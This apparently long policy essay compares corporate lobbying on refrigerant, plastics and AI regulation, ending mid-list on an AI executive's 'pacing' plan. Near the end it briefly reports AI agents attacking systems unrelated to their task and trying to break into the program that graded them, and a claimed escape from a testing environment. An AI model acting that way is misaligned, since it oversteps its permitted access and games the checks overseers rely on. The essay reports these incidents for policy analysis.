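BP and Shell do not fit the prediction well, because oil and gas remained almost their entire business and their solar and wind divisions were too small to replace it. Both companies were based in Europe, where governments supported Kyoto and open opposition would have hurt their reputations more. They also sold natural gas, which could gain customers if a limit on emissions penalised coal. Leaving a lobby was also a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a limit on oil sales.

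DuPont fits better. One of its employees gave the coalition's first testimony to Congress, in July 1989, when DuPont still owned the oil company Conoco, which it sold at the end of the 1990s. By the early 2000s DuPont had cut its own greenhouse gas emissions by more than two-thirds, largely by destroying waste gases at a few chemical plants.

In January 2007 DuPont helped found the US Climate Action Partnership, a group of companies and environmental organisations that asked Congress for a mandatory national cap on emissions. The group also wanted credit for companies that had already cut their emissions, which would have rewarded DuPont. The cap would have threatened few of DuPont's products at the time and increased demand for some, such as materials for solar panels.

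But BP's American branch was a founder too, and for three years it endorsed a binding limit that would eventually reduce demand for oil, BP's main product. It left in 2010, after the House of Representatives had passed a cap and while the Senate was still considering one. A cap on emissions gave BP more options than a cap on oil would have, because the company could sell gas and buy permits from other firms.

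### Refrigerant makers support a second phase-out

The HFCs that replaced CFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. HFC-134a, for example, warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 world use of HFCs was growing by 10% to 15% a year.

This time companies had substitutes on sale before governments agreed on a global limit. Honeywell, an American manufacturer, began work on them in 2000. By 2016 it had spent $500 million and committed $900 million in total, according to a press report reposted in *U.S. chemical companies* (graphittinews, 2016). Honeywell and DuPont developed HFO-1234yf, a refrigerant for cars that warms the climate less than carbon dioxide. A 2006 European law created the first large market for it by requiring car makers to stop using HFC-134a in new models.

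In 2015 DuPont moved its refrigerant business into a new company, Chemours, which EPA's *Timeline of actions on HFCs* (2016) calls the largest supplier of HFO-1234yf. Chemours depended far more on refrigerants than DuPont had on CFCs, but it also supported a limit. Owning a substitute therefore seems to have mattered more than how much a company depended on the restricted product.

Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation. It sets four schedules for cutting HFC production and consumption below a baseline derived mainly from each country's past use.

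| Countries | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
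| India, Saudi Arabia and eight other hot countries | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

Under the treaty, governments weight each HFC by its warming effect. They count 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a as 1.43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the newer estimate above would give. A country that used only this gas and had a baseline of 1,000 tonnes could use up to 150 tonnes from 2036. The treaty does not control HFO-1234yf, so it sets no limit on how much companies can sell.

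Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states accepted this limit in return for later deadlines. They wanted more time because some substitutes work less well in extreme heat. The limit did not threaten their oil exports.

By July 2026, 173 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Consumption in developing countries began to fall before their limits required it.

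### What the patents were worth

Honeywell held patents on using HFO-1234yf in car air conditioners as well as on ways of making it, so a rival that invented its own production process might still need Honeywell's permission to sell the gas. This gave Honeywell stronger protection than DuPont had in the 1980s from its process patents on HFC-134a. *Questions around financing and acquisition of new generation fluoro-chemicals still remain*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, predicted billions of dollars in profits for Honeywell and DuPont and attributed the high price of the new gases largely to their patents.

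An American industry group denied that patents were an obstacle to phasing down HFCs (Cooling Post's *Patents no barrier to HFC phase-down*). The record is mixed. *Status of Patents and Legal Challenges* (Taddonio, Sun and colleagues, 2021) found that European authorities had revoked seven of the eight relevant European patents, and that the remaining European and American patents would expire by 2024. But nine patents were still in force in China, some until 2029 or 2030. Patents may be one reason most cars made in China still used HFC-134a, but other factors, such as the new gas's higher price and China's later deadline, may also explain it.

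A court case divided the refrigerant makers in a way that fits the prediction. In 2015 the EPA banned HFCs from some uses under an older ozone law. Two producers, Mexichem of Mexico and Arkema of France, sued. Arkema had spent years fighting Honeywell's patents. Honeywell and Chemours joined the case to defend the ban, even though it covered one of their own products. The court ruled in 2017 that the law did not let the EPA force companies to replace HFCs they were already using.

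### The Senate vote of 2022

After the ruling, California and other states began writing their own HFC rules. Manufacturers preferred a single national rule, and in December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act with support from both parties. The act requires the EPA to cut HFC production and consumption by 85% by 2036, on the same schedule as Kigali.

Some Republicans had asked President Trump to send the Kigali Amendment to the Senate, but he never did (Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022)). President Biden sent it in November 2021. By then a domestic rule already required American companies to make the cuts, so ratification would cost them almost nothing extra. It would also protect their exports, because the amendment bans HFC trade with non-members from 2033.

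The US Chamber of Commerce told senators that it might count their votes on the Kigali Amendment in its annual scorecard. Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment* also reports an industry estimate that the amendment would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027. Robert Menendez, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that China had "doubled down on yesterday's chemicals" while the United States led in the alternatives. He expected the treaty to turn buyers away from Chinese companies, openly presenting higher costs for rivals as a reason to ratify it.

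The Senate approved the amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27 (Congressional Record, 2022). It needed 64 votes, 16 more than the 48 Democrats and allied independents present could supply. Twenty-one Republicans voted in favour and 27 against. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* credits business support with making Republican votes easier to win. Senators also agreed, 96 to 0, to declare that China was not a developing country and to ask the treaty's members to stop treating it as one. That gave sceptical Republicans some reassurance.

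### The US rules in 2026

The AIM Act still requires the 85% cut. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a refrigerant company's challenge to how the EPA carries out the Act (Kurt (2026), in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). However, the Trump administration has loosened separate rules on which refrigerants new equipment may contain.

A Biden-era rule would have limited refrigerants in new supermarket systems to 150 or 300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, depending on the equipment. In May 2026 the EPA raised the limit to 1,400 until 2032. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) sets a temporary limit of 700 for cold-storage warehouses and lets contractors install pre-2025 air conditioners until stocks run out. The agency expects the changes to save $976 million by 2050.

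Equipment makers that had prepared for the stricter rule objected to the delay. HillPhoenix, which makes supermarket refrigerators that run on carbon dioxide, had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory. John Hurst, director of the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, complained that the delay rewarded foreign companies "that did not invest" (Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*). His group succeeded the alliance that once lobbied against CFC controls.

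Contractors and distributors also objected that the new rule lets supermarkets go on buying equipment that needs HFCs, even though the total supply must keep shrinking. Supermarkets will then compete for a smaller supply with people who repair home air conditioners, and prices may rise. Three trade associations sued over this in June (PHCC (2026)). One of them had supported the AIM Act but sued the EPA in 2021 over the agency's first rule under it.

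Equipment manufacturers and an environmental group also sued, as did 18 states jointly with Washington, DC, and New York City. Food businesses asked to defend the looser rule in court. Alta Refrigeration, which builds industrial cooling systems, also defended most of the rule but sued because it thought the EPA had not relaxed the warehouse limits enough (Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA*; McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

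The prediction fits refrigerant and equipment makers better than food companies. Supermarkets spend little on HFCs and can get substitutes, but they have to pay for new equipment. The main American patents on HFO-1234yf should have expired by 2026. Manufacturers' continuing support for strict rules is therefore probably due less to those patents than to the factories and product lines they had already paid for.

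### The dispute over a cap on plastic

In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. The treaty would cover the "full life cycle" of plastics, but governments disagree about whether that includes limits on production. Nearly all plastic comes from oil, gas or coal, and world output has roughly doubled since 2000. Supporters of limits argue that waste systems cannot keep up with this growth. Opponents want to focus on collecting, reusing and recycling plastic.

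In April 2024 Peru and Rwanda proposed cutting the use of new plastic by 40% between 2025 and 2040. At the plastics treaty talks in Busan later that year, more than 100 countries supported a weaker proposal from Panama to adopt a global reduction target after the treaty took effect. Panama's proposal gave no figure, so companies could not know how much output they might lose.

Petrochemical companies oppose any cap on plastic production. They say it would raise costs and have unintended effects, such as pushing buyers towards heavier materials. Selling recycled plastic would replace only part of their business, because much waste is too dirty or mixed to replace new plastic, and competitors can recycle it too. For an oil company such as ExxonMobil, plastics are a small part of current sales but an important source of future growth as cars use less petrol. Any prediction of a firm's position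 on a limit therefore has to include the business it expects to have as well as its current business.

The American Chemistry Council represents makers of both refrigerants and plastics. In 2022 it welcomed the Senate's approval of binding cuts in HFCs (American Chemistry Council's *ACC Applauds Senate Ratification of the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2022)), yet its plastics division campaigns against a cap on plastic. Its members had patented replacements for HFCs but not for plastic.

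Companies that buy plastic, including Nestlé, PepsiCo, Unilever and Coca-Cola, have by contrast called for binding global rules on problem products, packaging design and manufacturers' responsibility for waste. They belong to the Business Coalition for a Global Plastics Treaty, launched in September 2022 by the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, which promotes reuse and recycling, and the conservation group WWF. These companies sell food, drink and soap, and can change their packaging more easily than a polymer maker can change its product. Common rules would also simplify the different packaging laws they face in each country.

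The coalition has supported reducing plastic production and use in general terms, but in the later rounds it put more effort into product rules than into a cap, which could make packaging more expensive. The consumer-goods firms fit the prediction only in part, because they have asked for binding rules but mostly for ones that would cost them little.

### Counting the lobbyists

The Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group that favours a production cap, counted lobbyists for the fossil fuel and chemical industries at successive rounds of the talks.

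| Round | Lobbyists counted |
|---|---|
| Nairobi, November 2023 | 143 |
| Ottawa, April 2024 | 196 |
| Busan, November to December 2024 | 220 |
| Geneva, August 2025 | 234 |

The Center and its partners searched the UN's provisional list of participants for people from companies in these industries, and from trade associations and other organisations with ties to them. They could miss anyone who hid such a connection, so the figures may be too low. But they also had to judge which organisations to include, and a person on the list might not have attended.

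The lobbyists in Geneva made up about one in eleven of the roughly 2,600 participants and slightly outnumbered the delegates from the European Union and its member states combined. Most were observers without a vote, but nineteen were in national delegations, which gave them access to closed meetings and possibly influence over their governments' positions. The counts show that the industry put a lot of effort into the talks, but not how much it changed them.

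### Geneva and the talks in 2026

The Geneva round was supposed to finish the plastics treaty. On 13 August 2025 the chairman, the Ecuadorian diplomat Luis Vayas Valdivieso, issued a draft with no limit on production, and dozens of countries rejected it. A second draft acknowledged that current production and consumption were unsustainable but still set no cap. The meeting ended on 15 August without an agreement.

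The plastics treaty talks work by consensus in practice because Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others objected in 2023 to rules that would have allowed votes. A few governments can therefore block a cap on plastic production that about 100 others want. Companies that oppose the cap need a government to block it for them. Governments that depend on oil revenue need little persuasion, and some own plastics makers themselves. Saudi Arabia's state oil company, for example, owns 70% of SABIC, one of the world's largest.

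American companies had a better chance of changing their government's position. The Biden administration signalled support for limits on plastic production in August 2024, and the American Chemistry Council objected strongly. By November the administration had retreated from a mandatory cap. Before the Geneva talks, the Trump administration went further and urged other countries to reject production limits. Industry pressure may have contributed to the first reversal, but US officials also doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty with such limits. The later change followed an election and fits the new government's wider support for oil and gas.

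Vayas resigned after Geneva, and in February 2026 governments elected Julio Cordano of Chile to replace him. Cordano has met informally with the heads of delegations, and some observers who want a strong treaty say the process excludes them (Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*). In October he said a deal was possible at the next formal round, in Nairobi in March 2027 (CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026)).

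Cordano's latest guide for negotiators, released at the start of December, says the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". He maintains that plastic products are not hydrocarbon derivatives in this context. The guide also offers wording that would exclude from the treaty either all production of new plastic or only the amount produced. A campaigner quoted in KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* said the guide "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". The European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste.

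Ross Eisenberg, president of America's Plastic Makers (the American Chemistry Council's plastics division), called the guide a positive procedural step, but he objects to an option in it that would phase out products containing harmful chemicals. If delegates adopt the exclusions, plastics makers could support the treaty for much the same reason the Global Climate Coalition supported the 1992 climate convention, which set no binding limit on emissions.

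## 2023 to 2026: AI firms call for regulation and lobby over actual laws

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and was the best-known frontier developer, a company that trains models among the most capable of their time. Later that month Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect the most advanced projects and restrict how companies used the resulting models. DuPont, by comparison, had fought controls on CFCs for 12 years before it asked for one.

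OpenAI was less enthusiastic about the European Union's AI Act, the one detailed law that governments were then writing. The Act was to put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and some legislators wanted to include general-purpose models in that category. In 2022 OpenAI had argued in a paper given to EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, as TIME revealed in June 2023. Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

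These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Altman wanted licences mainly for future, more powerful models. But nobody had drafted the licensing law, so OpenAI gave up nothing by supporting it. Other companies did not share its enthusiasm, and Google told the US government that it preferred to rely on existing regulators. By the time CSIS, a Washington think tank, published its study *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government had come to oppose state laws on frontier AI because it feared overregulation.

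### California's first bill

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and the state could have sued them. This ban would have been a binding limit on what companies could sell, although courts would have had to interpret "unreasonable".

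OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules and that a state law might drive engineers out of California. The prominent start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also opposed it, according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it.

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, asked for changes to the bill. It wanted the state to sue mainly after a disaster instead of enforcing detailed standards beforehand, and it objected to a new regulatory agency. Legislators adopted much of what it asked for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it regulated only large models,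 even those not used for anything dangerous.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's next attempt, SB 53, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but does not ban the release of any model. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and risk analyses, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, though it would have preferred a federal law (Anthropic 2025). It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Two technology trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill (OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*).

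OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 while the legislature was considering it. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed up to similar federal or European ones. After Newsom signed the bill that September, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards a national standard, and Meta called it a positive step.

New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, called the bill unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after negotiating changes that removed the ban on release and brought the bill close to SB 53. The final version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic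 welcomed it.

Companies became more supportive as the limits on release disappeared. The laws that passed also required little beyond what the largest developers had already promised. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had agreed at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish safety policies like those the laws required. Consumer-goods firms had likewise supported plastics rules that would cost them little.

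The companies also disagreed about whether states should regulate AI. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration to seek preemption of state AI laws. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year moratorium on such laws, and Anthropic lobbied against it. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reported that the lobbying angered White House staff working on AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Amodei later said that Anthropic also wanted one federal standard, but that the moratorium offered nothing to replace the state laws.

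### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, put duties on developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show they are meeting these duties.

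OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, although Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still follow the law, but may have to show compliance another way.

The safety chapter is stricter than the American state laws in one respect, because a company that signs it agrees to continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The company sets the criteria, subject to review by the EU's AI Office, so the strictness of this commitment depends heavily on the regulator. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the EU has since agreed to scale back the Act, and that a team of 36 is responsible for enforcement.

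### The Great American AI Act and the power to block a model

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). These developers would also have needed audits twice a year (IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*) from private organisations licensed by a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

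The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that this turned a floor under state regulation into a federal ceiling. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. But OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the proposal a productive step with many provisions worth supporting (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

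OpenAI and Anthropic published separate plans for federal regulation that June. The main difference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, was that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a model's release, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei compared the system to aircraft inspection (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

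Amodei published his essay on 10 June. Two days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026)). Mythos was good at finding security holes in software, and Anthropic had offered it only to selected partners. Fable was a public version with extra safeguards. According to a news report reposted by Sam Liccardo's office, Amazon had warned the government that users might be able to get around those safeguards, and Anthropic thought the warning had prompted the order.

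Anthropic disputed how serious Amazon's findings were. A company can support a power to block models and still object to a particular use of it, but the episode shows how hard it would be to agree on when a model is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's plan would have based that decision on tests by qualified outsiders. Four members of Congress, including Obernolte, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask about the order.

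### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would cover any model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. For example, it would cover a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with another 3 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

A developer's duties also depend on its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The table applies these rules to four invented companies, each with a single model.

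| Training operations | Three-year revenue | Three-year AI spending | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $30 billion | None |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 million | $3 billion | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $400 million | $3 billion | The same, plus a public safety framework, registration and a yearly audit |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $30 billion | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

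The first row shows a weakness in using computation to decide which models to regulate. If developers learn to train equally capable models with half the computation, a model that once took 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations will take 0.8 × 10²⁶ and fall outside the Act. The new official in charge, an under secretary of commerce, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The second row shows that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no products would avoid the heavier duties.

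The compute threshold, like the 200-tonne threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals, determines who must report and admit outsiders, but it does not cap training. A verifier would check whether a very large developer had reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it, so a fairly dangerous model could pass if its benefits were large.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, sale or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. A final order would last 90 days, and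 the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

These provisions would also protect developers. The secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing, the developer could go to court, and no other federal body could restrict a model on these grounds. Anthropic had no comparable protections in June. Chemical companies had wanted detailed inspection procedures for much the same reason.

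The bill also narrows the June draft's preemption. It would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, displacing much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

### How developers responded to the FRONTIER Act

Within a week Trahan published ten statements praising the bill, most of them from research and advocacy groups and none from an AI developer (Lori Trahan's office's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI was the first large developer to move toward supporting the bill. On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national rules and said OpenAI would probably support bills that materially raised safety standards (Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Six days later he told lawmakers that OpenAI supported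 parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal audit requirement.

OpenAI had also changed its approach to state laws. In July Lehane had warned that states should not take on highly technical safety reviews. In September he endorsed four California bills, one of which would let the state designate organisations to assess AI risks. He still preferred the federal government to do this. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before, and said a recent jump in capabilities had made it reconsider.

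That explanation is plausible, but two other things had changed. There had been a series of accidents, and three large states had adopted rules while Congress was discussing more. On the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the company most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. As with DuPont in 1988, we can't separate the effect of new evidence from that of an expected law.

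In his September article, Lehane also counts OpenAI among the supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. OpenAI did support the finished laws, but the article omits that it did not endorse SB 53 while the outcome was still undecided. Lehane wanted federal duties to apply only to a few leading laboratories, and opposed using them to restrict open models, which anyone can download.

Critics have long suspected that large AI companies want regulation to shut out small competitors. The FRONTIER Act would be a poor way to do that, because its heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. They would benefit more obviously from a single federal rule. In April 2026 Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that companies wanted one transparency rule instead of several state ones. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none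 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October Anthropic faced a backlash over its own leaked draft bill (Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

### Nvidia and limits on computing power

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train large AI models. A cap on computing power would limit sales of its main product, much as a cap on plastic would limit a polymer maker's sales. The limits Nvidia has fought so far concern who may buy its chips abroad. They don't cap how many chips American developers can use.

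The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that met the rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped the total computing power that companies could export to most countries. Nvidia condemned the rule as a threat to innovation and American leadership, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. Anthropic had wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten it.

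In April 2025 the government also began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, one of the slower chips, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and argued that they helped Chinese chip makers such as Huawei. The government reversed its decision on the H20 that summer. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

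Nvidia has also resisted compulsory location checks, which would let officials detect smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require them in exported chips. That August, Nvidia's security chief wrote that chips should have no "kill switches" or backdoors because hackers could exploit them. This argument applies less well to proposals that would only check a chip's location, without being able to disable it. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese regulators had just questioned it about possible tracking devices in its H20 chip. Later that year it developed optional software that let customers monitor their chips' location.

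The dispute divided the technology industry in 2026. The trade association ITI asked Congress to remove the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills from the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three and left the association in September, as Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) reported. Anthropic presents chip controls as a matter of national security, but they also make it harder for its Chinese competitors to train models, and Anthropic loses no sales because it does not sell chips. Its support for chip controls therefore fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than its support for safety laws does, since those laws bind Anthropic itself.

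### Money in the 2026 elections

Two groups of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides on AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a national law overriding state laws, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. The two groups' donors came largely from competing companies.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
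|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit |
| Race for New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. Brockman's donations were his own rather than OpenAI's. The Next Web suggests that he and the company could both be consistent if they opposed particular state rules rather than state regulation in general. Even so, he was funding attacks on a co-author of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI later listed among the laws it had supported. Meta funded separate super PACs for state elections.

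AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries alone. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who had campaigned on AI safety. The more cautious network lost that race despite spending nearly twice as much as its opponent, though Lasher was hardly an opponent of regulation. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

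Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which campaign finance experts he interviewed attributed to public hostility to AI. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, although it had $34 million available. It had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

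Its largest spending on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, from two of its super PACs, to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. The spending is therefore evidence of what donors wanted, but weak evidence of how voters would judge a binding limit. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

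### Where each company stood

| Company | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Did not endorse the bill; welcomed the law |
| OpenAI | EU code of practice | Signed |
| OpenAI | FRONTIER Act | Supported parts, including audits |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Sought changes, then gave qualified support |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed before passage |
| Anthropic | EU code of practice | Signed |
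| Anthropic | Three chip-control bills of 2026 | Supported |
| Google | SB 1047 | Opposed |
| Google | EU code of practice | Signed, with reservations |
| Meta | SB 1047 | Opposed |
| Meta | SB 53 | Welcomed the law |
| Meta | EU code of practice | Refused to sign |
| xAI | SB 1047 | Its founder supported it |
| xAI | EU code of practice | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 | Opposed |
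| Nvidia | Chip export caps and compulsory location checks | Opposed |

None of these developers backed any of these laws or bills while acknowledging that it would stop a model they planned to release. Anthropic came closest. It gave qualified support to SB 1047 and later asked for a government power to block models, including its own. But it did not identify any planned model that would fail the tests it proposed, and when an order restricted two of its models, it disputed the government's reasons. The companies that signed the EU's safety chapter also accepted a duty to stop if the risks became unacceptable, but they could initially decide for themselves which risks were unacceptable.

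## September to December 2026: AI developers propose limits on their own models

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Over the next twelve weeks six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, a bill drafted by Anthropic leaked to the press, and OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

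### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, companies had been using their models to help build the next ones, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. The attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He said milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

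He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He was not calling for a halt to training. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

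His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would give a team of outsiders roughly the access that an employee has.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
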